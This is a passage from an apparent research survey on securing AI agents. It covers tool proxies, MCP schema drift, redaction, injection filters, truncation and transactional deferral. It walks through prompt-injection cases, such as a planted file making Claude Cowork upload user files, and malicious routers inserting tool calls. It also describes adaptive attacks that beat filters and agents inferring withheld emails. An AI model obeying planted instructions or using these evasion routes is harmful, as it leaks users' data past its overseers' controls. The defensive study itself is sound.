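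In their trials on mock services, the boundary cut the rate of forbidden disclosures and effects from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the trials did not cover production write controls like this one. The agent can also get around a row limit by sending eight requests for 5,000 rows each. Preventing this requires a running total that the agent cannot alter. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a session's history and budgets for this kind of check. Even without a running total, the limit gives someone a chance to notice a mistake after 5,000 rows.

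### Proxies in current products

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server publishes each tool's name, description and schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. Because the calls share a format, one gateway can check calls to many different tools. Millstone and colleagues report that Redpanda runs its boundary at the MCP layer in production, though their results come from a simpler prototype.

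Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends a similar arrangement. In its example, the agent sends commands for Git, which manages versions of code, to an MCP server. The server forwards them to a proxy outside the agent's environment, and the proxy adds the credential.

The cloud version of Claude Code also uses a Git proxy, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. Git has a credential there that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the contents of the request, for example that the agent is saving its code to the configured branch, before attaching the real token. An attacker who controlled the agent could still put bad code on that branch, but could not take the token. Docker uses a similar method to protect the keys that sandboxed agents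 need for their model provider. The sandbox contains only a dummy value, and a proxy on the host computer writes the real key into outgoing requests.

Other proxies control where an agent can connect. When Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox on a developer's computer, the operating system restricts which files the commands can change, and their internet traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy allows only approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

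Fewer prompts may improve safety, since users were approving about 93% of them and, according to Anthropic, paying less attention as prompts increased. But the 84% figure measures the combined effect of the file restrictions and the network proxy on interruptions, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmful actions prevented.

A network proxy covers any script or program that the agent starts, which a tool gateway cannot do, but it has much less information about each request. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox checks only the name of the destination, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. To inspect the contents or add a credential, an operator needs a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, and has to make the agent's environment trust that proxy's certificates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Anthropic's sandbox blocks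 these connections, but a deployment that relies on the settings alone lets them bypass the proxy.

### Overhead, and tools that change after approval

The checks take very little time. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) presents an MCP proxy that runs on the agent's side and compares each call with the schema the user approved. The proxy added 0.47 milliseconds per call, a tiny fraction of the time that SafePred's predictions take. Most of the burden of proxying is probably the human work of writing connectors and policies and updating them as tools change.

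Those changes can make a policy ineffective. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a computer, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. Its next release added an optional argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual standard. But a policy written for one shell may not restrict the same text in another. Similarly, if the database tool gained an option that also deleted linked records in other tables, an earlier policy would have no rule about that option.

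Some arguments carry authority, meaning that their value determines what the tool acts on, where data go or how a command runs. When a tool's schema changes, Ameur and colleagues' proxy keeps the user's approval only if A′ ⊆ A, where A is the set of value combinations that the old schema allowed for these arguments and A′ is the set that the new one allows. Otherwise the proxy suspends the tool and asks for approval again. This is the reverse of a compatibility test, which checks that the new version accepts every call the old one did. By default the proxy treats every argument as carrying authority, so it still checks arguments with misleading names.

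The researchers examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 compatible changes to tool schemas. Of these, 412 widened what a caller could supply. Some were harmless additions, but the researchers' own review found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with real authority. The changes that an automatic labeller flagged as dangerous came from only six servers, so we cannot tell from this sample how common the problem is.

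Under their rule, users would have received 645 requests to re-approve existing tools. Asking after every schema change would have produced 1,197 requests. Asking only after incompatible changes would have produced 617 but missed all 412 widenings. The team also surveyed eight MCP products and could determine the behaviour of six. None of those six prompted users for new approval when a tool's schema widened.

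The rule cannot detect when a tool's behaviour changes but its schema does not. This is a particular problem for tools hosted on someone else's server, which can change at any time after approval. Ameur and colleagues also used a scripted agent in their demonstration, so they have not tested how a live model would use the wider arguments.

### Harm through permitted routes

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) describes a weakness that the security company Prompt Armor found in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork's network proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account with that service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy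 let the traffic through because its destination was allowed.

Keeping the user's credentials away from the agent did not prevent the attack, because the attacker supplied a credential. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that copy of Cowork. The company now describes an entry on a list of allowed addresses as a "capability grant", because it allows everything the agent can do at that address.

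A tool gateway can distinguish an upload from other requests only if its connector covers the operation. Millstone and colleagues warn that any operation the connector omits falls outside the policy, so the operator has to deny it or control it separately. Hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the tool still responds to calls. In the outage example, a connector might limit the "delete" operation correctly but omit a maintenance routine that also deletes records. Denying every unmapped operation closes this gap, but the agent then loses useful operations until someone maps them.

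### The intermediary as a target

An intermediary keeps credentials in one place, which makes them easier to protect but makes a failure more damaging. It may also be less well tested than the software around it. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself had failed.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied API routers, which forward an agent's requests to one of several model providers. A router sits between the agent and its model, rather than between the agent and its tools as a tool proxy does. It can read and change everything that passes through it. If it alters a response from the model, the agent may carry out a tool call that the model never proposed.

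The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, such as commands that run hostile code or leak private data. They recorded models' normal responses on three programming tasks, then replayed them through a router that inserted one malicious call per run. The simplest of their four insertion methods replaced the model's response, and the subtlest generated a new response with the call blended into it. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

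None of the agents blocked any malicious calls. Automatic review of actions didn't help, because the review requests also went through the malicious router. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action.

Fu and colleagues then added two safeguards to Claude Code. An allowlist permitted a call only if the internet domains and software packages in it were approved. Alternatively, a separate language model reviewed each call over a connection that bypassed the router. The ranges in the table cover four reviewing models.

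| How the router inserted the call | Malicious calls blocked: allowlist / model review (%) | Harmless calls among those blocked: allowlist / model review (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the response | 34.9 / 49.9–64.4 | 35.5 / 9.0–41.0 |
| Added a call to the response | 44.1 / 40.3–51.1 | 29.7 / 13.9–49.2 |
| Added a call and rewrote the explanation | 31.1 / 41.5–51.8 | 43.9 / 12.9–53.2 |
| Generated a new response around the call | 30.8 / 39.1–50.8 | 43.8 / 14.3–51.7 |

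Even in the best result, more than a third of the malicious calls still ran. The allowlist cannot catch a harmful edit that mentions no domain or package. Developers might not notice the attack from their results either, because the task completion rate fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model, when the router replaced responses.

Fu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 428 routers, in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router, appeared on a public package site and collected users' credentials. Anthropic's deployment guide lists LiteLLM among the programs that can hold credentials for an agent.

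A proxy on the tool side would offer some protection against a bad router, because it applies the same limits to forged and genuine calls. But 277 of the 400 malicious calls were commands for the agent's own computer. These would never reach a remote tool's gateway, so a sandbox would have to contain them. Fu and colleagues tested neither defence.

### What a refusal reveals

Even a secure intermediary can reveal information when it refuses a call. Suppose an attacker has planted instructions that lead an agent to request an employee's salary record, and the intermediary refuses because the agent lacks permission. If the intermediary answers "not found" for missing records, the refusal reveals that this one exists. The agent can then email that fact to the attacker, and repeated requests can reveal which records the company protects.

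*Causality Laundering* gives this pattern its name. The agent never receives the protected record, so a system that tracks data flow finds no link between the refused read and the email. The paper also cites evidence that agents can infer from blocked calls alone that they are being monitored.

Vaguer refusals reveal less. Millstone and colleagues' boundary returns only a general failure, without naming the policy or giving a reason. This gives an agent little help in correcting a mistake, whereas Soteria's list of available actions helped a model to correct itself. An agent may still learn something from vague refusals by comparing which of its requests fail.

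*Causality Laundering* describes ARM, a layer that leaves the refusal unchanged and restricts what the agent does next. ARM records each refused call and links it to the call that follows. Nobody can inspect the model's reasoning to see whether the refusal influenced that next call, so ARM treats the call as influenced and blocks it.

The evidence for ARM is limited to three hand-built attacks, with no live model. ARM blocked each one in under a millisecond. A simpler tracker that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three. Only one involved a refusal. The other two tested whether ARM could follow untrusted data through an intermediate tool and tell trusted from untrusted fields in a single result.

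The test did not measure false alarms, which could be frequent, because an agent has good reasons to act after a refusal. Because ARM links a refusal only to the next call, it can also miss a leak that comes later. Taken literally, the published rule would also block too much, because each blocked call counts as a new refusal and would cause ARM to block the next one. In the outage, if the intermediary refused the deletion, the agent would naturally tell the operations team next that the disk was still full, and ARM would block that message.

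## Redacting or shortening what the agent gets back

Sanitised execution edits a call's result before the agent reads it. This is too late to stop the call's own effect, but it can prevent harm from later calls. An agent cannot paste a secret key into a message if the key never entered its context, and it cannot follow a planted instruction that it never read.

Agents with unrestricted read access sometimes leak sensitive data. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 models 41 office tasks in a simulated company and let them read the data in every system. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 249 disclosed sensitive data, such as patient identifiers, to the wrong audience. In 266 runs, the model followed misleading text that the researchers had planted in the company's records.

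### Six kinds of edit

The possible edits differ a great deal in what they can guarantee.

| Edit | Example in the outage | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a field | Drop the "notes" field from every customer record | The agent does not receive that field in this result | The same fact appears elsewhere, or the agent works it out |
| Masking a pattern in free text | Blank out anything in a log that looks like an access key | Only that text matching the rule disappears | A key in an unfamiliar format passes |
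| Replacing a value with a consistent stand-in | Show one customer's address as "customer-17" everywhere | The agent can match records without the replaced value | The remaining details identify the customer |
| Stripping injected instructions | Delete a planted line that tells agents to send the key away | Nothing firm, because software has to recognise the instruction | An attacker rewords it, or the filter deletes text the task needs |
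| Capping records | Return at most 100 orders | A firm limit per call | The agent calls again, or the 100 include sensitive ones |
| Cutting text by length | Return the first 20,000 characters of a log | A firm limit on length | Secrets inside the limit pass, and evidence outside it disappears |

Stand-ins work well when the agent has to connect records but doesn't need to know whom they are about. If "customer-17" replaces a customer's address in both the log and the order table, the agent can still link a failed order to the log line that explains it. Blanking out both addresses would remove that link. If the agent later has to write to this customer, an intermediary must put the real address back, much as a proxy replaces a dummy key with a real one.

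Removing a field gives the best protection against a leak, but the software has to know which fields a result contains. MCP has let tools declare the structure of their output only since mid-2025, and most don't. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, of which only 234 declared their output structure. For the rest, somebody has to write a description and keep it up to date, or search the text for patterns instead.

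### A boundary that edits requests and replies

The boundary that Millstone and colleagues built at Redpanda narrows requests and edits replies. Only a permitted call reaches the service and produces a reply. If a policy denies a call, the call ends there. If a policy defers it, the boundary stores the narrowed request and sends nothing.

On the way out, the boundary adds the policy's conditions to the agent's query, lowers the limit on the number of records and removes any fields that the agent may not write. On the way back, it applies four steps to the raw reply R:

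what the agent receives = clean(mask(select(filter(R))))

Filtering comes first and drops whole records. Selecting then keeps only the approved fields of the remaining records, and masking hides values or patterns inside those fields. The last step cleans up the content surrounding the records, such as error messages.

This order matters because a filter may depend on a field that the agent must not see. Suppose a policy restricts the agent to one team's issues and also hides who owns each issue. The filter has to read the owner's name before the boundary removes it. The boundary also counts the records after they arrive, in case the service did not apply the limit in the request.

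Masks for free text have no natural order of strictness, as numerical limits do, so the boundary applies them in a fixed sequence and uses replacement text that cannot trigger another mask.

### Fewer finished jobs, more safe ones

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on imitations of Jira, which tracks engineering issues, and ServiceNow, which handles service requests. They ran 71 tasks three times each under 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for a total of 3,621 trials. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They mainly compared agents whose prompt contained six data-handling rules with agents that had the same prompt and also worked behind the boundary.

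A "trace failure" means that protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. Language models judged whether the agent had finished the requested job. A run counted as safe and useful only if the agent finished allowed work with no trace failure and without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

| Outcome, as a share of trials (%) | No rules or boundary | Rules in the prompt | Rules and boundary |
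|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Requested job finished | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Safe and useful | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

The rules in the prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers but did little to keep protected data out of their context. In a separate test with Sonnet, a second model reviewed each of the agent's messages and could replace unsafe ones, but 58.6% of trials still had a trace failure because the reviewer acted only after the agent had read the data and made its changes.

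With the boundary, agents finished fewer jobs but did more of them safely. Out of 100 trials with rules alone, agents finished the job in about 79, but only 22 were safe and useful. In most of the others, the agent read or changed something the policy protected. With the boundary, agents finished about 61 jobs, and 59 trials were safe and useful. That would be a large gain for an organisation that has to clean up after each leak, but not for one that cares only about finished work, since the completion rate fell by 18 points.

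The raw gain in safe and useful work is 36.9 points, but a few large families of similar tasks contribute heavily to it. When Millstone and colleagues gave each of their 35 families equal weight, the gain fell to 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). With a second judging model, the gain was 19.1 points. With equal weighting, the boundary also reduced trace failures by 41.2 points.

Much of the fall in finished jobs may come from the choice of tasks. The policy denied the requested operation in ten of the 71 tasks and deferred it in two, and the judge counted none of the protected runs on those twelve tasks as finished. The twelve make up 17% of the tasks, so they could account for nearly all of the 18-point fall if unprotected agents usually completed them. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

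The researchers added the edits to the Sonnet agent in stages to find out which ones mattered. With controls on whole records, 46.7% of trials had no trace failures. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking whole fields while restricting writes raised it to 88.6%. Masking patterns in free text brought it to 100%, although the test contained only credentials and other secrets that the researchers had planted. The share of finished jobs fell from 75.1% to 66.2% over these stages.

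The comparison has weaknesses. The imitation services mishandled the combined query in 116 of the main trials, though excluding those trials only lowered the result from 41.2 points to 40.5. The researchers were also testing a design their own company uses in production, but they have published the transcripts, so others can check the scoring.

### Hidden values that agents worked out

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full boundary, the agent's answer contained an email address that the boundary had withheld. The agent had seen the person's name and the company's usual address format, and combined them. In some cases it did so while explaining why it would not disclose the address.

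Another agent used the search function, where the boundary masked an email field in the results but still let the agent filter by it, and the service reported the number of matches. A search for "@partner" matched two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" matched one each. Statistical databases have long had the same problem, since several counts that are harmless on their own can together reveal a private fact. The trace check recorded no failure because no protected value had appeared.

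A value removed from one result can therefore still affect what the agent observes. A stricter system could round the counts, refuse searches that match very few records or limit the number of searches. Banning all filters on hidden fields would break the boundary's own policies, which need such filters to decide which records an agent may see. Millstone and colleagues tested none of these defences.

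### Removing planted instructions

Injected instructions are harder to filter out than secrets, because a secret is a definite value, while an injection is ordinary language that has to be separated from the surrounding text. The crudest filters block the whole result when they suspect an injection. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested one such filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 34.7% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 69.1% to 7.2%.

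One filter labels each token by whether it belongs to an instruction aimed at an AI system, and deletes only the tokens that do. It keeps an email's request for its human reader to make a payment, but deletes a sentence telling the reader's email assistant to forward bank statements. The filter is a small model that cannot follow instructions, so an attacker cannot simply order it to let the text through. Its stronger version reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 3.5%, and the agent finished 77.3% of tasks when there was no attack.

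Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a general language model instead. It receives the user's task and the tool's result, and rewrites the result to leave out anything that looks like an injection. On AgentDojo, attack success against GPT-4o fell from 57.7% to zero. Under attack, the agent finished 69.2% of its tasks, up from 50.0%. With no attack, it finished 74.1%, down from 83.0%, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse, and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to content that the filter had removed.

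The two studies report different success rates for attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent, 34.7% and 57.7%, although both name the same benchmark and type of attack. Their results for the two filters are therefore not directly comparable.

Other filters look for different signs of an injection. *PISanitizer* (2025) tells a model to follow any instruction in the text, then removes the parts that attracted the model's attention. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence with the user's request and removes those that depart from it, along with related sentences nearby. Both papers report attack success near zero in their own tests.

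Such results are easier to achieve than they appear, partly because the benchmarks are flawed. Agent Security Bench, another common test, placed the attacker's tool among the agent's selected tools whether or not the agent had chosen it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3% with no defence. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced the bill that the agent had to pay, so no filter could have made the task possible to complete.

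### Attackers who adapt

A bigger problem is that most benchmarks use fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can try again. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that adapts over six rounds. A language model reviews the injections tried so far, guesses what kind of defence is stopping them and writes a new injection. It is given only the success rate of each attempt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave their attacker more help. When ordinary injections failed, it tried templates that disguise the instruction as harmless data about the document, then used a language model to refine the attack over ten rounds with feedback from the defence.

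The table compares attack success before and after this adaptation. The rows from Ma and colleagues are for a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo, and the other rows cover only AgentDojo's chat tasks.

| Filter | Tested by | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | Ma and colleagues | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | Ma and colleagues | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter, a rewriting model | Ma and colleagues | 12.6 | 33.4 |
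| PromptArmor, which finds and deletes injections | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 8.0 | 75.5 |
| The team's own rewriting model | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 0.0 | 30.0 |

A filter that stops every fixed attack may still fail against almost a third of adaptive ones. The failure rate depends on the model. Adaptive attacks beat PIGuard only 4.6% of the time on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is harder to fool. Even when there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested.

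The filter from Das and colleagues was not part of either comparison, but it was attacked by people who had the source code and could see which words it removed. Their attacks succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% with the filter off. Some attacks split keywords with hyphens, a weakness that later training fixed. One attacker rewrote the instruction as a "third-party compliance rule", and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not defend against this.

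Vague requests make such disguises easier. Ma and colleagues separated tasks in which the user spells out the action from open-ended tasks such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. An attacker can add an item to a to-do list without writing anything that looks like an injection. In the outage, asking the agent to "find out why the service is down" is safer than asking it to "do whatever the log recommends".

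A filter that removes instructions can miss false information, because false information doesn't have to contain an instruction. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two chat channels first. The ticket system listed the ticket as solved, but planted chat messages said someone had reopened it. Agents reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs.

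An attacker can also imitate the structure of a result. Tools often use brackets, quotation marks or similar characters to separate fields. An attacker who types these characters into a comment may get a model to treat part of the comment as a separate, trusted field. Filters can strip the characters, but web addresses and file paths that the agent needs also contain them. In tests described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), stripping them lowered attack success but also greatly reduced how much work agents completed.

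### Checking destinations as well

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a filter with a check on where the agent's next action goes, since some injections will get through the filter. The check accepts a recipient or account that the user named, or one that a read-only tool returned in a field meant for identities, such as an email's sender. It normally refuses an address that appears only in free text, because anyone could have written it there. If a log contains a planted line telling agents to send the key to an outside address, the check refuses that address however persuasive the line is.

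Users sometimes want the agent to use an address from free text, such as meeting notes. Fixed rules allow some of these cases, and a local language model can reconsider many of the others. The filter keeps a record of the text it removed, and if the address was in that text, the software never sends the case to the model. Without this safeguard, the model approved a payment to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

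Under AgentDojo's standard attack, no action went to an attacker's target in any of 12 combinations of model and task suite. But one of the filter's rules removes text in exactly the format of that attack, so the result is weak evidence for the filter. The destination check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks generated by a trained attacking model. Fewer than 1% of these succeeded on average, but the attacking model could not adjust to the defence.

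The check cannot detect what a message contains. If the outage agent includes the key in its report to the operations team, the message goes out because its destination is legitimate. Only redacting the key at the first read would prevent that leak.

### Cutting output by length

Truncation is usually meant to stop a single command from filling the agent's context. The limits vary widely. SWE-agent, a research agent for programming tasks, allows 100,000 characters by default, or roughly 25,000 tokens, according to *TurnCost* (2026). The gateway in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark cuts results at 32,000 characters and adds a request to narrow the query or read page by page. The prompt also includes a warning not to treat the number of results on a partial page as the total.

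*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines the code of seven agent frameworks. One, smolagents, deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters, while langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters. Three don't shorten results at all, so only the model's context limit restricts how long a result can be.

To see what such cuts can do, suppose the outage agent restarts the ordering service and the command prints 1,200 lines of 80 characters each. The first 609 lines report normal start-up steps. Line 610 reports that the disk has no space left. The remaining lines are complaints from other programs that cannot connect to the ordering service, except for line 1,150, where the service prints its secret key. With a limit of 20,000 characters, the agent receives 250 lines:

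| What the software keeps | Lines the agent receives | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 1–250 | The service is starting normally |
| The end | 951–1,200 | The network has failed |
| Both ends | 1–125 and 1,076–1,200 | A normal start, then a network failure |

All three versions omit the line reporting the disk error, and two of them include the key. An agent that receives the end of the output might change network settings that were not at fault. Under SWE-agent's limit, it would receive all 96,000 characters, or about 24,000 tokens. If the output is split into pages of 250 lines, the disk error is on the third page, so the agent finds it only if it reads that far. A search for the first few lines that mention a failure would find the disk error at once, because it comes before the failures it caused.

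Some software saves the full output where the agent can search it. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) moves any output of more than 8,000 characters to a file, then receives a notice that recommends only search methods available to it. This preserves the evidence but doesn't keep secrets from the agent, which can open the file.

### What truncation costs and saves

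Few tool results are long enough to be cut, but most long tasks produce at least one. *TurnCost* reports cuts in only 0.92% of 56,164 tool results, but 367 of 600 runs had at least one. The agent narrowed its query in its next action in 76.9% of cases when the notice of the cut included advice on how to do so, and in 44.0% when the notice only marked the cut. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only 50 cuts lacked advice and the two kinds of notice were not randomly assigned. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a less encouraging finding, that agents rarely ask for the rest of an overlong response.

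Shortening what an agent gets back can create extra work for it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* describes an experiment in which an agent diagnosed problems from recorded system activity, with the model, tools and task held constant. Tool calls rose from 53 to 68 when the researchers restored a step in the software that cut the data, and to 76 when they also reversed the data's order, so that the cut left different parts.

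There is little good evidence on whether a particular limit on the size of tool results changes how many tasks an agent completes. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 programming tasks and calls the result inconclusive. The logs kept only 2,000 characters of each tool result, so the researchers could not tell whether the smaller limit had ever shortened one.

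Researchers know more about a related method, in which software removes old results from the context after the agent has used them. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that this halved the cost of programming agents compared with keeping everything, and that the agents solved about as many tasks as when a language model summarised the old results. With search agents, the benefit depended on the model. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points for one model and 0.1 for another. When removal turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the agent had often used many more tokens searching again for pages it had lost.

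Removing old results can also raise costs. Model providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, but only if all the text before it is unchanged. Deleting an old result changes that text, so the provider has to process everything after it again at full price. In one experiment in *Context Has a Price* (2026), continually removing old results raised costs by 101% when reused input cost a tenth of the normal price, and lowered them by 29% when there was no discount. Costs broke even when reused input was about 40% of the normal price.

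All these measurements concern cost, extra work or task success. There is little evidence that truncation makes agents safer. Millstone and colleagues tested record limits only together with other controls, so the effect of the limits alone is unknown. Removing old results can do little against prompt injection, because the agent has already read the text and may have acted on it. Cutting text can even add risk if it removes a warning, such as a last line in the deletion preview stating that the command will also delete linked records in other tables.

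## Holding effects back until the whole task can be checked

Simulation, proxying and redaction each deal with one call or one result at a time. Some harm comes from several calls together, and a check on any one of them will miss it. With deferral, the agent works through its task while software keeps the effects of the agent's actions from becoming lasting or visible to others until a check has covered the whole task.

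### Acceptable calls that add up to a leak

Suppose the filter in the outage example misses the secret key because its format is unfamiliar. The agent reads the logs, as it must. It then summarises them, and the summary quotes the line with the key. Finally, it posts the summary to the operations team's chat channel, as the engineer expects. Each step is reasonable, but together they show the key to everyone in the channel. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, use almost exactly this case to argue that safeguards should judge an agent's whole task. (They are a different team from the one that built SafePred.)

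*ToolGuardian* (2026) gives a similar example with two tools that are harmless on their own. One reads a database and the other updates projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Each passes inspection because neither can both read sensitive data and send data out. But an agent that uses one after the other can send private records to an outside service.

If a harmful run and a harmless run look the same to a check, it has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, tested this with 38 pairs of business tasks. Everything known before execution was identical for the two runs in each pair, but one run also made a hidden change. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging in advance, allowed both runs in 8 pairs and withheld both in 30, so it let 8 hidden changes through and stopped 30 harmless runs. A check that observed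 the actual changes was right about all 38 pairs. The design of the test guarantees that result, but the test does show that a smarter judge would not help if it had only the same advance information.

Schneider's monitor would stop the leaking message at the last call, so the leak alone doesn't justify holding effects back. Holding matters for earlier effects, such as the deletion, which the monitor lets through. If the agent later finds that something else filled the disk, only a system that held the deletion can cancel it without having to restore the data.

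### Transactions, sagas and output that nobody can recall

Databases have offered this kind of protection for decades. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. In a bank transfer, the database takes money from one account and adds it to another, but other users see neither change until the transaction commits. If something fails before then, the transaction aborts and the database discards both changes.

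In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) restate the standard guarantees of database transactions for agents. Their data-analysis agent treats each round of exploring, executing and validating as one transaction, and discards the files and memories from a failed round. They report results 10.6% better than leading agents, but this measures the quality of the analysis, not its safety.

A database often locks the data a transaction uses, so a long transaction can make other users wait. To avoid this, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987. A saga divides a long job into short transactions that commit immediately, and pairs each with a compensating action. If the fourth step of a trip booking fails, the software cancels the first three. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that sagas repair effects after they have happened. They therefore don't help with irreversible effects,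 such as a sent email. Few agent systems offer even this kind of repair. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

Researchers who study crash recovery met the same difficulty and named it the output commit problem. A program that regularly saves its state can return to an earlier state after a crash, but it cannot take back what it has already sent to a printer or a customer. It therefore has to hold each output until no crash could return it to a point before that output. Agent systems apply the same rule to mistakes as well as crashes.

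### How Cordon runs a task

Cordon sits where the agent's software sends out tool calls. It ties every call in a task to one transaction, which can span many steps and retries, and handles each call according to what it affects.

Cordon keeps local changes in a private copy. After the outage agent edits the configuration file, it sees the new version whenever it reads the file again, while the running service still has the old one. Cordon runs each of the agent's commands in a temporary copy of the working files and blocks network access unless the tool has declared that it needs the network. Afterwards, Cordon lists every file that the command created, changed or deleted.

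Holding changes back in a private copy reveals effects that don't appear in the request. In one test, an agent ran a routine helper script that also added data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Only the script appeared in the request, but the extra write showed up in the private copy, and Cordon blocked it.

Outward actions, such as messages and requests to other services, go into a queue called the effect outbox. Each entry records the action's destination, its content, the earlier results it is based on and whether it has approval. The entry also has an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

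Cordon also records which earlier results each action used. In the outage, this record would link the log to the summary and the summary to the chat message. The validation step follows these links, so it can trace the message back to a log containing a key even if the summary rewords the log. One rule stops anything derived from a secret from reaching an unauthorised destination. Other rules prevent untrusted text from justifying a change to a sensitive file, and limit each approval to one action, destination and period.

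A task T may commit only if three conditions hold:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)

Here E is the set of outward effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. The task must satisfy the current rules, every outward effect must still be in the queue, and Cordon must still be able to discard the local changes. If these conditions hold, Cordon copies the approved local changes into the real workspace and releases the queue. If validation fails, it discards the local changes and the queued effects.

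Discarding a private copy is quick and thorough. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted failures three times each. Cordon discarded the failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no stray changes, and the task could continue in all 15 runs. Git's usual restore commands left a median of 73 differences, mainly because Git ignores untracked files. A more drastic Git clean-up allowed 12 of the 15 runs to continue.

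### What Cordon's results show

To test containment, the researchers wrote 45 risky workflows that combine nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm, such as mass deletions and secrets sent out in altered form. An agent with no safeguards produced the harmful effect in all 45. They also wrote adapters that imitate existing defences, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. These adapters stopped 14 workflows before commit, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

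The gap is large, but the same people built the workflows, the adapters and Cordon, and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation. Every workflow also contained a violation, so a gate that refused everything would have scored 45 too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives the approach some outside support, reporting that defences that track data held up better against adapted attacks than checks on individual tool calls did.

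False alarms are harder to judge. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, it scored 100% with and without Cordon. Cordon evidently doesn't disrupt ordinary work of this kind. But the hard cases are harmless tasks that resemble leaks, and these benchmarks probably contain few of them.

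The outage is one such case. An honest message saying that the disk was full comes from the same log as the key, so the record marks it as derived from a secret. If the chat channel is not authorised to carry such material, Cordon stops the message, much as Schneider's monitor would. If the channel is authorised, this rule would also allow a message that quotes the key, so a scan of the message itself is still necessary.

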